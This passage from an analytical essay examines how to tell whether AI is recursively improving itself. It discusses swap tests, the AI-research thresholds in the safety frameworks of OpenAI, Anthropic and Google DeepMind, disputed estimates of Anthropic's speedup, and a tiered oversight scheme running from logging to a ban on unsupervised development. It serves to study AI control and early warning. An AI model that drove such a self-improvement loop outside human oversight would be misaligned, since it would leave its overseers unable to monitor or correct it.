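Both systems should start from today's code, because neither can have been trained on improvements that nobody has made yet. If the company used last year's code, the newer system might do well only because its training data included the improvements that engineers had made since then.

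Recruiting people for such a comparison is harder. When METR (2026) compared software developers working with and without AI, more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it, which probably made the measured benefit too small. A company's researchers might be just as reluctant to spend a month working with last year's model. Running both systems without people avoids this problem but measures only what the AI can do by itself, and most of the current benefit may come from people and AI working together.

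METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder, which compares how much an AI and a human have to spend to achieve the same improvement. AI's early results were underwhelming in a contest to train a small language model quickly. The same calculation for two generations of AI would show whether the newer one achieves more improvement per dollar, even if it costs more per token.

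A swap test would still have limits, because a trick that saves compute on a small model may fail on a large one. The test would also take computers away from other research. But its result might be easier to publish than the evidence Anthropic redacted, since a ratio such as 18% to 10% reveals almost nothing about the methods behind it.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list capabilities requiring stronger precautions. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list AI research as one of these capabilities. Companies revise these documents, so the table gives the date of each version.

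| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | The model can cause "dramatic acceleration", illustrated as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one |
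| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

OpenAI's higher threshold uses the phrase "recursively self improving", but OpenAI explains it as fully automated AI research. Every threshold in the table measures either how much human work AI can do or how fast progress is.

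A company could cross these thresholds without building a better improver. Suppose OpenAI built one good AI researcher and ran 100,000 copies of it, which let the company produce new models in a fifth of the time. It would meet the higher threshold even if no later model was any better at research than the first. Conversely, MetaRSI's updated improver beat the original when both started from the same system, but a result on that scale would not come near any of these thresholds.

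A threshold based on past speed also depends on which years are used as the baseline. On Epoch AI's index, the rate of progress had already almost doubled in 2024, so a company that compared 2025 with the years before 2024 could have found a large acceleration before AI was doing much research. The cause of an acceleration therefore matters as much as its size. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic used the index for its model Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company saw an upward bend in its scores but attributed it to advances by human researchers. It adds that the slope reflects the work that went into a model, not what that model will contribute to the next one.

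How close Anthropic is to its threshold is now disputed. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

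METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the stronger view of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed." The estimates are so close to the threshold, and their intervals so wide, that a single number cannot show whether it has been crossed.

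### Routine development or recursive self-improvement?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is trying a different approach. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks what separates routine development from "true" recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need extra protection. The second question is about how a company uses a model rather than how the model scores on tests. The same model might fix bugs in a billing system or design the training run for its successor.

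The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement in two steps. First, an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable. Then it uses the improved version to make further improvements, which creates a compounding loop. Under this definition, Claude writing a payment page would be routine development. Claude rewriting the code that trains the next Claude would complete the first step if the new model was meaningfully better. The second step would require the new model to make further improvements.

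The first step is easy for a company to document. The second is much harder, because a company that uses its newest model to work on the next one will appear to have a loop whether or not the newer model contributes more than the old one would have. Compounding is also the most demanding of the five claims in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, and showing it requires repeated swap tests. The institute itself expects recursive self-improvement to emerge gradually from many advances in models and tools, and a line between "routine" and "true" is hardest to apply to a gradual process. It also notes that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

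### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The question is difficult for a company because one model writes the code and a different model benefits from it. If Claude writes part of the training program for its successor, the first Claude does not change, and people choose the data, buy the chips and decide to start the training run. An OpenAI employee described a similar division of labour to Scribner (2026) in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, with AI systems running the experiments and people directing them.

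Some people avoid the problem by using two definitions. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* uses "easy" RSI to mean that AIs replace human researchers and develop better AIs, and "hard" RSI to mean that a system changes its own design but keeps its memories and goals. Companies are pursuing easy RSI, which doesn't require any individual system to improve itself.

Counting the whole company as the self, with its people, models and computers, includes too much, because successful engineering companies were getting better at developing their products long before they used AI. This definition does fit the economics, since the company produces one model after another, but it is more useful to ask how much of the improvement depends on the AI. Researchers can use a swap test to measure how much depends on whichever part they exchange, so they can credit the model, the harness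 or the staff without first agreeing on which of them is the self.

Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would work, because AI agents are often many copies of one model and their ideas may converge. In one experiment Salvaggio describes, agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they responded poorly to feedback and kept using approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio argues that gains on benchmarks with automatically checkable answers do not show progress in this kind of judgement.

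This is a good objection to the idea that today's agents could run a laboratory alone. It applies less to METR's finding, which concerns a company where people still choose research directions and notice dead ends. These people supply the new information that a closed loop would lack, and their involvement is also the reason to hesitate before calling the process *self*-improvement.

### Strict tests and early warnings

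If recursive self-improvement is dangerous because it is fast, a strict test may confirm it too late. METR's review of the 15 July models appeared sixteen weeks later. At twice the old pace, research would advance as much in those sixteen weeks as it previously did in more than seven months. Repeated swap tests across several generations of frontier models would take even longer. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that waited for full automation could miss the period when precautions would help most.

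Under a loose test that counts any use of AI to write code, almost every software company qualifies and the label no longer serves as a warning. The label also becomes useful for selling things. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw both "some marketing" and sincere beliefs in Anthropic's account of its productivity. It also quotes an analyst who noted that start-ups focused on this trend had received very large early investments. Salvaggio points out that METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

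A company gains from appearing to be ahead, but it also has a reason to understate its progress, because it may face costly precautions once it admits to crossing a threshold. Anthropic's public statement in August sounded more definite than its private analysis, and it erred on the side of understating acceleration. These mixed incentives are a reason to have outside evaluators for early warnings as well as for scientific claims.

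Conitzer argues that there are not yet even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, which makes it hard to decide how early a warning has to come. One practical response is to attach different precautions to different amounts of evidence. A proposal from China, in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's regulatory plans for concentrating on capabilities and catastrophic risks without dealing with the separate parts of the loop. It suggests five levels:

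| Level | What the AI does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research | No extra restrictions |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and access; compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
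| 5 | Completes the full recursive loop | No unsupervised development; international evaluation |

Under this scheme, the first precautions don't require proof that an improver has got better. Levels 2 to 4 depend on what the AI is doing, which a company can see from its own records.

The same separation would help with the existing thresholds. A measured doubling of progress, even one with an uncertain cause, is enough to justify closer monitoring, because the harm from waiting could be large and monitoring takes fairly few resources. A scientific claim that the company's AI has become better at improving AI also needs a swap test, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published for its research as a whole.
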